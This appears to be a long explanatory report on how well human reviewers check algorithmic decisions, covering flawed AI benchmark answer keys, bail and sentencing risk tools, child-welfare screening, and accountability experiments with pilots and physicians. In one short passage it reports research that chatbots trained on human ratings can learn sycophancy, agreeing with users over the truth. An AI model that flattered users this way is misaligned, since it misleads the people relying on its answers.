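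Errors in 6% of the human-made answers matter much more when the AI is wrong 5% of the time than when it is wrong 30% of the time. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports on 103 image models tested on nearly 11,000 images. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the apparent errors were on images whose labels the researchers had flagged as wrong.

Programming tests have a similar problem. Many companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, to measure how well AI writes code. A solution counts as right only if it passes automated tests. Programmers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix. Three experts reviewed every problem in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

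OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a new audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not consistently solved. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that the solution did not need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

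These percentages do not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model. But 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, so at least 16% of the 500 were flawed even though three experts had approved each one. OpenAI also found that some of the solutions were in leading models' training data, which makes scores too high.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. According to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, while others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

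In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 308 errors on six physics tests and attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the AI. One automatic grader gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the same quantity appeared as √6P/18 in the answer key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on one of the tests, and 78.7% after the experts fixed the grading and removed faulty questions. Part of that rise could come from the change in questions, since only 116 of the original 202 remained.

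Audits like these can overstate the AI's accuracy. On four of the six physics tests, the experts examined only questions that the AI had been marked wrong on every time, and OpenAI's first audit also started from a model's failures. This method can find correct answers that a faulty key marked wrong, but it misses cases where the AI and the key made the same mistake. In the yes-or-no example, auditors could find the 48 right answers scored as wrong but would never look at the two wrong answers scored as right. A fair audit would also check a random sample of the answers marked right.

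Some questions may have no single right answer. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied tests in which an AI must decide which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. Three professional dictionary editors reviewed the disputed cases separately, and they agreed only moderately on the hard ones. Merging closely related meanings raised both the editors' agreement and the AI's accuracy. If experts can't agree on an answer, a reviewer's disagreement with the answer key is weak evidence of a mistake.

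### Mistakes that carry over into training

An AI that learns from labelled examples also learns the mistakes in the labels. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many examples, but the AI learns consistent mistakes as if they were a real pattern.

Philippov and colleagues measured this effect on word meanings and found that bad labels were part of what had held specialised systems back. For years, these systems had scored around 79% to 83% on the standard test, and researchers had assumed that they needed better designs. Philippov and colleagues used recent language models to relabel the human-labelled examples on which most of these systems were trained, then retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

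They also scored the same fixed answers against three successively improved versions of a test's answer key. GPT-5.5 rose from 85.4% to 91.8% and then 95.6%. SANDWiCH, a specialised system trained on the old examples, fell from 86.6% to 86.1% and then 85.2%, going from slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 to ten points behind. SANDWiCH had probably learned some of the mistakes in the old labels and had been getting credit for them. Models based on GPT-5.5 helped choose which labels the editors reviewed, which could have favoured GPT-5.5. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after that selection, also gained 3.3 points from the final correction.

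Chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and these ratings can also be consistently mistaken. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that if raters prefer answers that agree with the user to answers that are true, the chatbot can learn to agree with users.

Reviewers can add to the problem when an organisation treats their decisions as correct and trains its AI on them. If the bank retrained its system on the decisions Tomas signed, the system would learn from his 85 harmful overrides as well as his 60 corrections.

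## Court and agency records: what happens when officials override an algorithm

Judges and child-welfare workers have used algorithms for years, and their records show how people review an algorithm's output when it is part of their job. But for many cases the records don't show what the right decision was, which is a worse problem than recording it incorrectly.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score, calculated from the defendant's record, that estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The court eventually learns whether releasing someone was a mistake, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released, as with the applicants Tomas's bank refuses.

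Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge releases 90 of them and detains the ten who worry her most. Nine of the 90 are arrested again. Releasing all 100 might have led to anywhere from nine new arrests, if none of the ten had been arrested again, to 19, if all of them had. Because the ten were detained, we don't know how many would have been arrested again, so we can't tell how good her overrides were.

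In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared 62 bail judges with an algorithm. They first tried assuming the best about everyone the judges had detained, and then the worst. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the assumption, which was too wide a range to be informative, so they needed a better method.

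### Comparing judges with the algorithm

The judges worked in a large mid-Atlantic city and decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The city's algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk scores for a new arrest. Judges released 54% of these defendants, and they detained 12% of those it recommended releasing (counting people who could not pay their bail as detained). Overall, they overrode 18% of the recommendations.

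A judge may override the algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than the people who chose its cut-off, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. Only the second reason tests her skill at prediction, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the algorithm did would get the same result, however strict she was.

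This still requires an estimate of how the detained defendants would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues could make one because each defendant went before whichever judge was on duty, so judges working similar shifts saw similar mixes of people. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed misconduct, meaning that they missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the line to estimate that the misconduct rate would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. They repeated this for the defendants below each risk score, which gave the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate.

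Misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at the judges' own release rates, an increase of 15% relative to the average. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

That last figure is the most striking and the least certain, with a plausible range from about 41% to 97%. The 90% is firmer. It barely changed when Angelova and colleagues counted only the most serious kinds of misconduct, or weighted each offence by its cost to society. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best for the judges about the few remaining defendants, at least 87% still did worse than the algorithm. (Angelova and colleagues report the same main findings in the version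 that the Review of Economic Studies published in 2025. The detailed figures here come from the 2023 version.)

Angelova and colleagues also point out that the court could have achieved a lower misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The rate among the defendants whom judges released was 15.9%, and it would have been 14.7% if everyone had been released. But the total amount of misconduct would have risen. Judges released 83% of defendants, so about 13.2 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with 14.7 if everyone had been released. Releasing everyone would also have kept 17 more people in every 100 out of jail, and many people might accept that trade-off.

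### What the better judges did differently

Estimates of individual judges' performance are too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably, which makes it hard for a court to let only its best judges override the algorithm. To study differences between judges, Angelova and colleagues used a looser split, calling judges "high-skill" if the estimated chance that they did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. A judge with an 80% chance of doing worse therefore still counted as high-skill.

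Even so, the high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's on average, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher. Some of that gap is luck, because the groups were chosen by their results. But judges who did badly in the first half of their cases also tended to do badly in the second half, so some of it is skill.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, which is another reason not to judge reviewers by their override counts. Experience, political party and having a law degree did not predict skill either. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but that result was barely statistically significant, and police experience was one of several characteristics tested.

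Both groups also used the facts in the algorithm's calculation in much the same way, but they differed in their use of private information. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, so the other things they considered seem to have helped. The low-skill judges did worse than their model and would have decided better by consistently following their own habits.

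The pretrial reports suggest where the low-skill judges went wrong. Compared with the high-skill judges, they were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were more willing to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although these factors did predict misconduct. In a survey, the low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

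The low-skill judges also overreacted after a hearing for a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release before trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case gave almost no information about the next defendant. Yet over their next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, the effect was gone by the fourth shift. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that elections can have a similarly brief effect.

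The high-skill judges may also have done better because of the conditions they set. They were more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, and less likely to demand money. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, these conditions may partly explain why the people these judges released had lower misconduct rates, along with the judges' choices about whom to release. That would be just as good for the public, but it would mean that part of the judges' advantage came from having more options than the algorithm, which could only recommend detention, release, or release with check-ins.

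### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Angelova and colleagues studied no judges who worked without the algorithm, so they could not test whether it improved judges' decisions. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial from 2017 to 2019 that made this test possible. The official deciding on bail received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment used in many American courts, only in even-numbered cases. The PSA came with a recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the person on a "signature bond", which requires no payment in advance. Officials could use the scores but did not have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

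Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The judge departed from the recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often when he could see it. But seeing it did not significantly change how often he was right, defined as requiring cash bail only from people who would be arrested again if released without it.

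The data can show whether the judge's mistakes rise or fall when he sees the PSA, but not how many he makes in total, because nobody observed what people required to post cash bail would have done without it. Chance decided which cases came with the PSA, so about the same share of people in each half would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of those people when he sees the PSA, he must be requiring needless cash bail from fewer of them.

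Ben-Michael and colleagues used only part of the data and describe their results as an illustration of the method. The final results are consistent with theirs. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), Danser, Greiner and colleagues report that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. But 28% of people in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

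The trial may have understated the PSA's effect. One official, Commissioner Jason Hanson, decided the overwhelming majority of cases. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* that he thought he had learned to guess part of the PSA's calculations when he did not have them. If so, the two halves of the trial differed less than the researchers intended. He also believed the PSA had improved his decisions, and said he would be "astonished" if it had no effect.

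### Putting limits on what nobody knows

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had replaced the judge's decision. The trial had no cases decided by the recommendation alone, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data.

The judge and the PSA make equally good decisions when they agree, so comparing them depends only on the cases where they disagree. The earlier preprint, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), reports on the half of the trial in which the judge did not see the PSA's recommendations. Out of every 100 people in that half, he gave signature bonds to about 21 for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. The total rate of disagreement implies that he required cash bail from roughly ten others for whom it recommended a signature bond.

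For the 21, we know what happened. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that seven were arrested again and 14 were not. Following the PSA would have avoided seven of the judge's mistakes and added 14 needless demands for bail. For the ten, we don't know, so we try both extremes:

| | If all ten would have stayed out of trouble | If all ten would have been arrested again |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mistakes among the 21 | 7 more | 7 more |
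| Change in mistakes among the ten | 10 fewer | 10 more |
| Total change from following the PSA | 3 fewer | 17 more |

With these numbers, the PSA could be slightly better than the judge or much worse. But if needlessly requiring bail is twice as bad as failing to require it from someone who is arrested again, the PSA does at least one unit more harm than the judge, whatever the ten would have done. The real method can narrow the range further by combining information from both halves of the trial.

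The PSA's recommendations would have led to clearly more needless bail without significantly reducing missed arrests. Overall, Ben-Michael and colleagues could say with confidence that the judge was better than the PSA if needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed arrest. Below that weight, the data did not settle which was better, and they did not clearly favour the PSA at any weight tested. The paper's statement that replacing the judge gives worse results therefore depends partly on how one weighs the two mistakes, although for non-white defendants the PSA was significantly worse even at equal weights.

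Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an openly available language model, and asked it to decide whether to require bail. It too was harsher than the judge and would have required bail unnecessarily in many more cases. Llama 3 is now an old model, but a newer one would have had the same few facts about each person's age, charges and record.

### Why the two studies disagree

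Most judges did worse than an algorithm in one study, while the judge did better than an algorithm in the other. These findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies compared different things.

The cut-off is probably the most important difference. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the unadjusted recommendation, which was stricter than the judge. A tool that ranked people perfectly could still do worse than the judge in such a test if its cut-off was too low. The cut-off also affects reviewers. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apart from any effect of the risk prediction itself.

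Matching the release rates also removes the need to weigh releasing someone who commits misconduct against detaining someone who would not. If two rules release the same number of people, and one releases ten fewer who go on to commit misconduct, it must release ten more who do not. It makes ten fewer mistakes of each kind, so it is better however one weighs them. In Dane County, the judge and the PSA would have released different numbers of people without cash bail, so which is better depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistakes.

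The algorithms also differed in quality, and it follows from the arithmetic of review that officials can more easily improve on a weak one. The mid-Atlantic city built its algorithm from local records, and the algorithm predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The PSA's developers designed it to work anywhere in the country, and Danser and colleagues suspect that it did not sort people well in Dane County. People there with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores.

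The trial was also dominated by one judge, Hanson. If about one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, Hanson may just be one of them, so the trial provides some evidence about Hanson's decisions but very little about judges in general.

Hanson also had more information, because a prosecutor and a public defender spoke at nearly every hearing. The defender might mention a job or family nearby. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing began, and the prosecutor was almost never there, so they had less chance to hear the private information that can help.

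The explanation about cut-offs could be tested with the data Ben-Michael and colleagues have published, by resetting the PSA's cut-off to match the judge's release rate and repeating the comparison. If the PSA still did worse, the weak score or the judge's extra information would be a better explanation. Until then, neither study is a good basis for a general rule about whether courts should let judges override algorithms.

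### When an override serves another aim

Both studies evaluate bail decisions by what the defendant does next. This is reasonable for Angelova and colleagues' study, because the law in that city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It fits Dane County less well, because Wisconsin law allows cash bail only to make sure that people come to court, while Ben-Michael and colleagues' main results concern new arrests. They found similar results for missed court dates, so the mismatch probably did not affect their conclusions.

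Bail may also fail to achieve its aim. Danser and colleagues estimate that the bail decision would change the behavior of only about 5% of people in Dane County. Requiring cash bail from someone who would be arrested again counts as a correct decision, even if the person pays, goes home and is arrested anyway.

Sentencing decisions are harder to evaluate, because judges may legitimately care about much more than future crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. The state introduced the scores in the early 2000s for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep many low-risk offenders out of prison. If a person's score was low enough, the guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation, but judges kept the final decision.

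The scores influenced judges. People whose scores fell just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed the recommendation for fewer than half of the people it would have kept out of prison or jail. The overall number of people locked up did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

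Part of the reason is how judges treated young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

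A judge who gives a 19-year-old a lighter sentence may accept the score's estimate of his risk but think he deserves leniency. If so, she has put less weight on preventing crime than the score's designers did, which is not a prediction error, and someone who disagrees should argue with her about the purpose of sentencing. A researcher who scored these overrides by reoffending would still count many of them as harmful. Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors, and therefore how much algorithms could help. They expect the same reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions, even where the law allows judges to consider only risk.

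That objection only slightly weakens Angelova and colleagues' results. They repeated their comparison within groups of defendants, including age groups, where a general preference for releasing younger people should matter much less. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Officials may also override an algorithm for bad reasons. In the Virginia courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, a difference that no legitimate aim of sentencing explains. Without the judges' reasons, an auditor may not be able to tell from the records alone whether an override reflects mercy, prejudice or a mistake.

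Accountability lets others judge an official's reasons for an override, which accuracy scores do not measure. A judge can tell an appeal court that she reduced a sentence because the defendant was 19, and the court can decide whether the law allows that. She could not give race as her reason. An organisation that wants to evaluate overrides should therefore ask reviewers to record whether they think the algorithm's prediction is wrong or are pursuing some other aim. It could then test the predictions against outcomes and have someone with authority review the aims. Reviewers can write down a respectable reason that was not their real one, so the organisation would also need to check whether they apply that reason to everyone alike.

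### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, accidentally created a good test of whether reviewers notice errors. Since 2016, workers on its child-abuse hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. The tool uses county records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. Workers need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate the cases with the highest risk of removal.

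After the tool went into use, the county discovered that some database searches were wrongly returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers had seen on the job with the scores the tool should have produced. The workers, who did not know they were being tested, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

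This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors, but the circumstances were favourable. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had the information that the tool had lost. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so following them would often have done little harm. "Wrong" here means only that the score differed from what a working tool would have shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore give good reason to keep a person involved in case a system breaks down, but they do not show that workers make better decisions than the tool when it works properly.

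In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that workers in the same county reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table below shows the share of children whose reports led to an investigation, and the share whose reports would have led to one if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk.

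| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' decisions were clearly less unequal than the tool's would have been. But the gap was almost the same as before the tool arrived, so workers seem mainly to have kept the tool from widening it. The cut-off also affects the tool's gap, which would have been 11.7 points if the county had automatically investigated only the top-scoring children, whose cases need a supervisor's approval to dismiss.

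A smaller gap is not necessarily better, because it could mean that workers failed to investigate Black children who were in danger. Correcting the data reversed the accuracy comparison that should have helped to settle this. The tool alone appeared to be 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers who used it in the original data, but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the figures show which was better.

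Better data might not solve the problem, because an investigation can lead the county to remove a child from home, an outcome the tool predicts. The workers also disagreed with the tool's measure of success. Stapleton and colleagues compare scoring them on the tool's predictions to judging players at a game they are "not actually playing". The workers were deciding whether a family needed an investigation, and a child may need help now even if the county is unlikely to remove the child later.

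Comparing workers with the tool alone also leaves out what workers might learn from the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared decisions made with and without access to a risk score. Access reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. One explanation is that workers who saw a low score compared a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. An algorithm could therefore make workers' decisions about some children fairer even if its own recommendations would be less fair overall.

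## Whether being answerable makes reviewers more accurate

The case for human review relies partly on the claim that people check a decision more carefully if they will have to answer for it, though they might simply agree with the computer. Researchers have tested the claim on students, pilots and doctors, and court records show how judges behave when they become easier or harder to blame.

### Students and pilots in simulated flight

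*Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the best-known experiment. Students used a simplified flight simulator with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes this kind of task in a related experiment with 80 students. Those students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were.

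In that related experiment, students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong response, students who had it followed the recommendation an average of 3.9 times out of six, so their correction rate was at most 35%. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, below its actual 94%, but this general doubt did not make them look at the gauges.

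Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, and others for narrower things such as speed. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. So it matters what people have to answer for. If a bank holds a reviewer accountable for how many files he closes, it gives him a reason to check less. Spatola similarly warns that productivity targets and time pressure encourage staff to accept a system's output routinely.

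A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. However, few organisations would use an aid that unreliable.

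The evidence from professionals is weaker. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported less bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found no significant effect from making airline pilots accountable for their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experiment had made them accountable. Feeling accountable may have made them more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel accountable.

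Pilots may also have felt responsible already, in which case the experiment added little, and the results for students overstate what an employer would gain by reminding experienced staff that they are accountable. This explanation fits Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, in which paying radiologists for accuracy did not make them significantly more accurate.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

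The most direct recent test is a Chinese trial reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026). Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult.

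For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, and then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise. The groups received different messages about responsibility:

| Group | Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
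|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full | The physician alone is responsible | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal | The physician and the AI are equally responsible | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic | A prompt to verify and take responsibility when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Only the dynamic group's accuracy differed significantly from the control group's. It was 12.5 points higher, with a plausible range of 4.3 to 20.7. The equal group's accuracy was 9.6 points lower, but the plausible range ran from 19.9 points lower to 0.7 higher. However, its confidence was clearly a poorer match for its accuracy. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility may have led these physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

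Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, which does not support the argument that people check a decision better when they must answer for it. But the trial was too small to settle the question, because the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 9 points lower to 10 points higher.

### The cue or the responsibility?

The dynamic group differed from the controls in at least three ways. According to the trial's protocol, these physicians saw how confident the AI was, and when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, a prompt told them to verify the information and to take responsibility for the final decision. The trial cannot separate the effects of these differences.

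Members of the full-responsibility group also knew that they were responsible, but they did no better than the controls, so responsibility alone probably does not explain the dynamic group's result. The timing of the reminder, the instruction to check, or the AI's confidence might explain it.

The pattern of revisions gives some reason to think the confidence display helped the dynamic group. The equal and dynamic groups both revised their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, and Liu and Wu found no significant difference between the equal and dynamic groups' revision rates. The accuracy of first diagnoses didn't differ significantly across the four groups either, so the dynamic group seems to have been better at choosing when to revise. A reminder of responsibility might change a physician's threshold for acting, but it contains no information about which advice is wrong, whereas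 the AI's confidence might. This is only a guess, however, because Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence across the experiments they pooled.

The article does not give GPT-5.2's accuracy without physicians, so we can't calculate how often physicians corrected its errors or harmfully overrode it. Language models usually do well on exam questions. If this one was right in nine cases out of ten, even the dynamic group's final answers were less accurate than the model's, and the prompt may have helped mainly by getting physicians to accept good advice. But that makes it hard to explain why the equal group, which also revised more often, did so badly.

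The prompt also appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed. When they agreed, the physician went straight on to the next case, so the prompt could not help with a mistake they had both made.

The trial's short sessions and late registration are further reasons for caution. The registry record, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), lists sessions of about ten minutes, so physicians had less than a minute per case. A prompt to check may help more when people are rushing. Liu and Wu submitted the record on 22 April 2026, almost three months after the trial ended and two weeks after the journal received their article.

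The researchers explain that they had already filed their plans on another site, AsPredicted. According to the article, they did this before collecting data, but the protocol says only that it was before "formal analysis". The journal's editor thought the risk of bias was low and made an exception to the usual rule, but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. The result may still be right despite the late registration, but a difference this large between groups of 24 needs to be replicated. A better trial would include a group that sees the AI's confidence and the instruction to check, without any mention of responsibility.

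A trial of whether accountability improves accuracy would also need to make someone accountable. The physicians in Liu and Wu's trial read a statement that they were responsible, but the session had no follow-up and nobody was going to ask them to explain a diagnosis, so they had no forum in Bovens's sense. The trial tested reminders of responsibility, which are easier to provide than accountability and may well have less effect.

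### When a recommendation takes some of the blame

Judges can face consequences for their decisions, particularly if they have to win elections. In Kentucky, Albright studied what happened when bail judges received a recommendation but little new information.

Soon after an arrest, a court official would phone a judge and describe the case. The official could mention whether a simple checklist rated the defendant's risk of misconduct as low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes. From June 2011, a new state law recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The checklist did not change, and there was still no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving the official a reason as short as "flight risk".

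A recommendation may affect who gets the blame for a decision, as well as informing the judge. If it only provided information, the law should have changed nothing, since the risk levels were already available. The public sees a judge's mistake only when someone she released gets into trouble, and after the law passed, she could point out that she had followed the legislature's advice. As Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". On this theory, judges should have become more lenient wherever the recommendation applied.

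The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be lenient with those just below it. The gap had been 6.5 points before the law, partly because a "high" label sounds worse and partly because more of the defendants above the line had felony convictions. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves an estimated effect of 6.2 points.

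The law also required officials and judges to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases, based on the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Allowing for the other 20% gives an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the line received lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30% to 40%.

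Judges also became more lenient with defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. The share of these defendants given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges could have learned very little about them from a "low risk" label, so this is good evidence that the recommendation influenced decisions in some way besides giving judges information.

Albright's study is weaker evidence that the recommendations influenced judges by protecting them from blame. Albright did not measure how exposed judges felt, and supports this reading with anecdotes, such as reports of New York judges saying that they released people only because the law forced them to. Kentucky's judges may instead have thought that the legislature was entitled to set bail policy, or may have wanted to avoid giving a reason. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance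 with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a more general possibility, that people treat a recommendation as the default and are reluctant to depart from it. Fear of blame is only one possible reason for that reluctance.

The study also measured leniency, not accuracy. Easing judges' fear of blame could have improved their decisions if the fear had been making them detain people needlessly, or worsened their decisions if it had been making them suitably careful.

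### Judges before an election

Elections increase the pressure on judges. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that this kind of scrutiny will not make judges use algorithms more effectively.

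Under scrutiny, the judges followed the algorithm more often, but their decisions did not clearly improve. This is a little surprising, because most judges in the researchers' earlier study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Perhaps there were too few extra detentions to affect the overall rate much, or judges deferred to the algorithm in cases where their doubts had been justified.

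Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the algorithm's recommendation was lenient, and the judges facing election became stricter when it was strict. In both cases, the judges moved towards the decision that was easier to defend. A judge who detains a high-risk defendant on an algorithm's advice has little to fear from voters, even if the defendant would have returned to court.

Judges can also predict how voters will react. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountable people often put in more effort and make better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party wants can make decisions worse. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of accountability among managers, describes a similar problem called policy bolstering, in which people who must justify themselves favour the style of reasoning that their group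 prefers. If Tomas knows that his manager trusts the system, having to explain himself to that manager may just make him agree with the system. He has more reason to look at the file if he must answer to an ombudsman whose view he can't guess.

### Answerable for what?

A reviewer can be answerable for how a decision turned out, for how well they checked it, or for departing from the AI's decision. These kinds of accountability encourage different behaviour, and organisations often combine them without saying so.

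Making reviewers answerable for outcomes encourages them to avoid the mistakes that other people will see. This works well when every mistake is visible, as in the flight simulator, where each event had a right response, but badly in lending. Suppose the AI recommends 200 borderline loans, of which 20 would default, and the bank judges Tomas only by defaults. If he approves them all, his record will show 20 failures. He can avoid this by refusing them all, even though 180 of the applicants would have repaid. Outcomes also depend on luck. Psychologists have often warned that people who are answerable for results make worse judgements, but forecasters who make many predictions over several months can do better when they are answerable for their accuracy.

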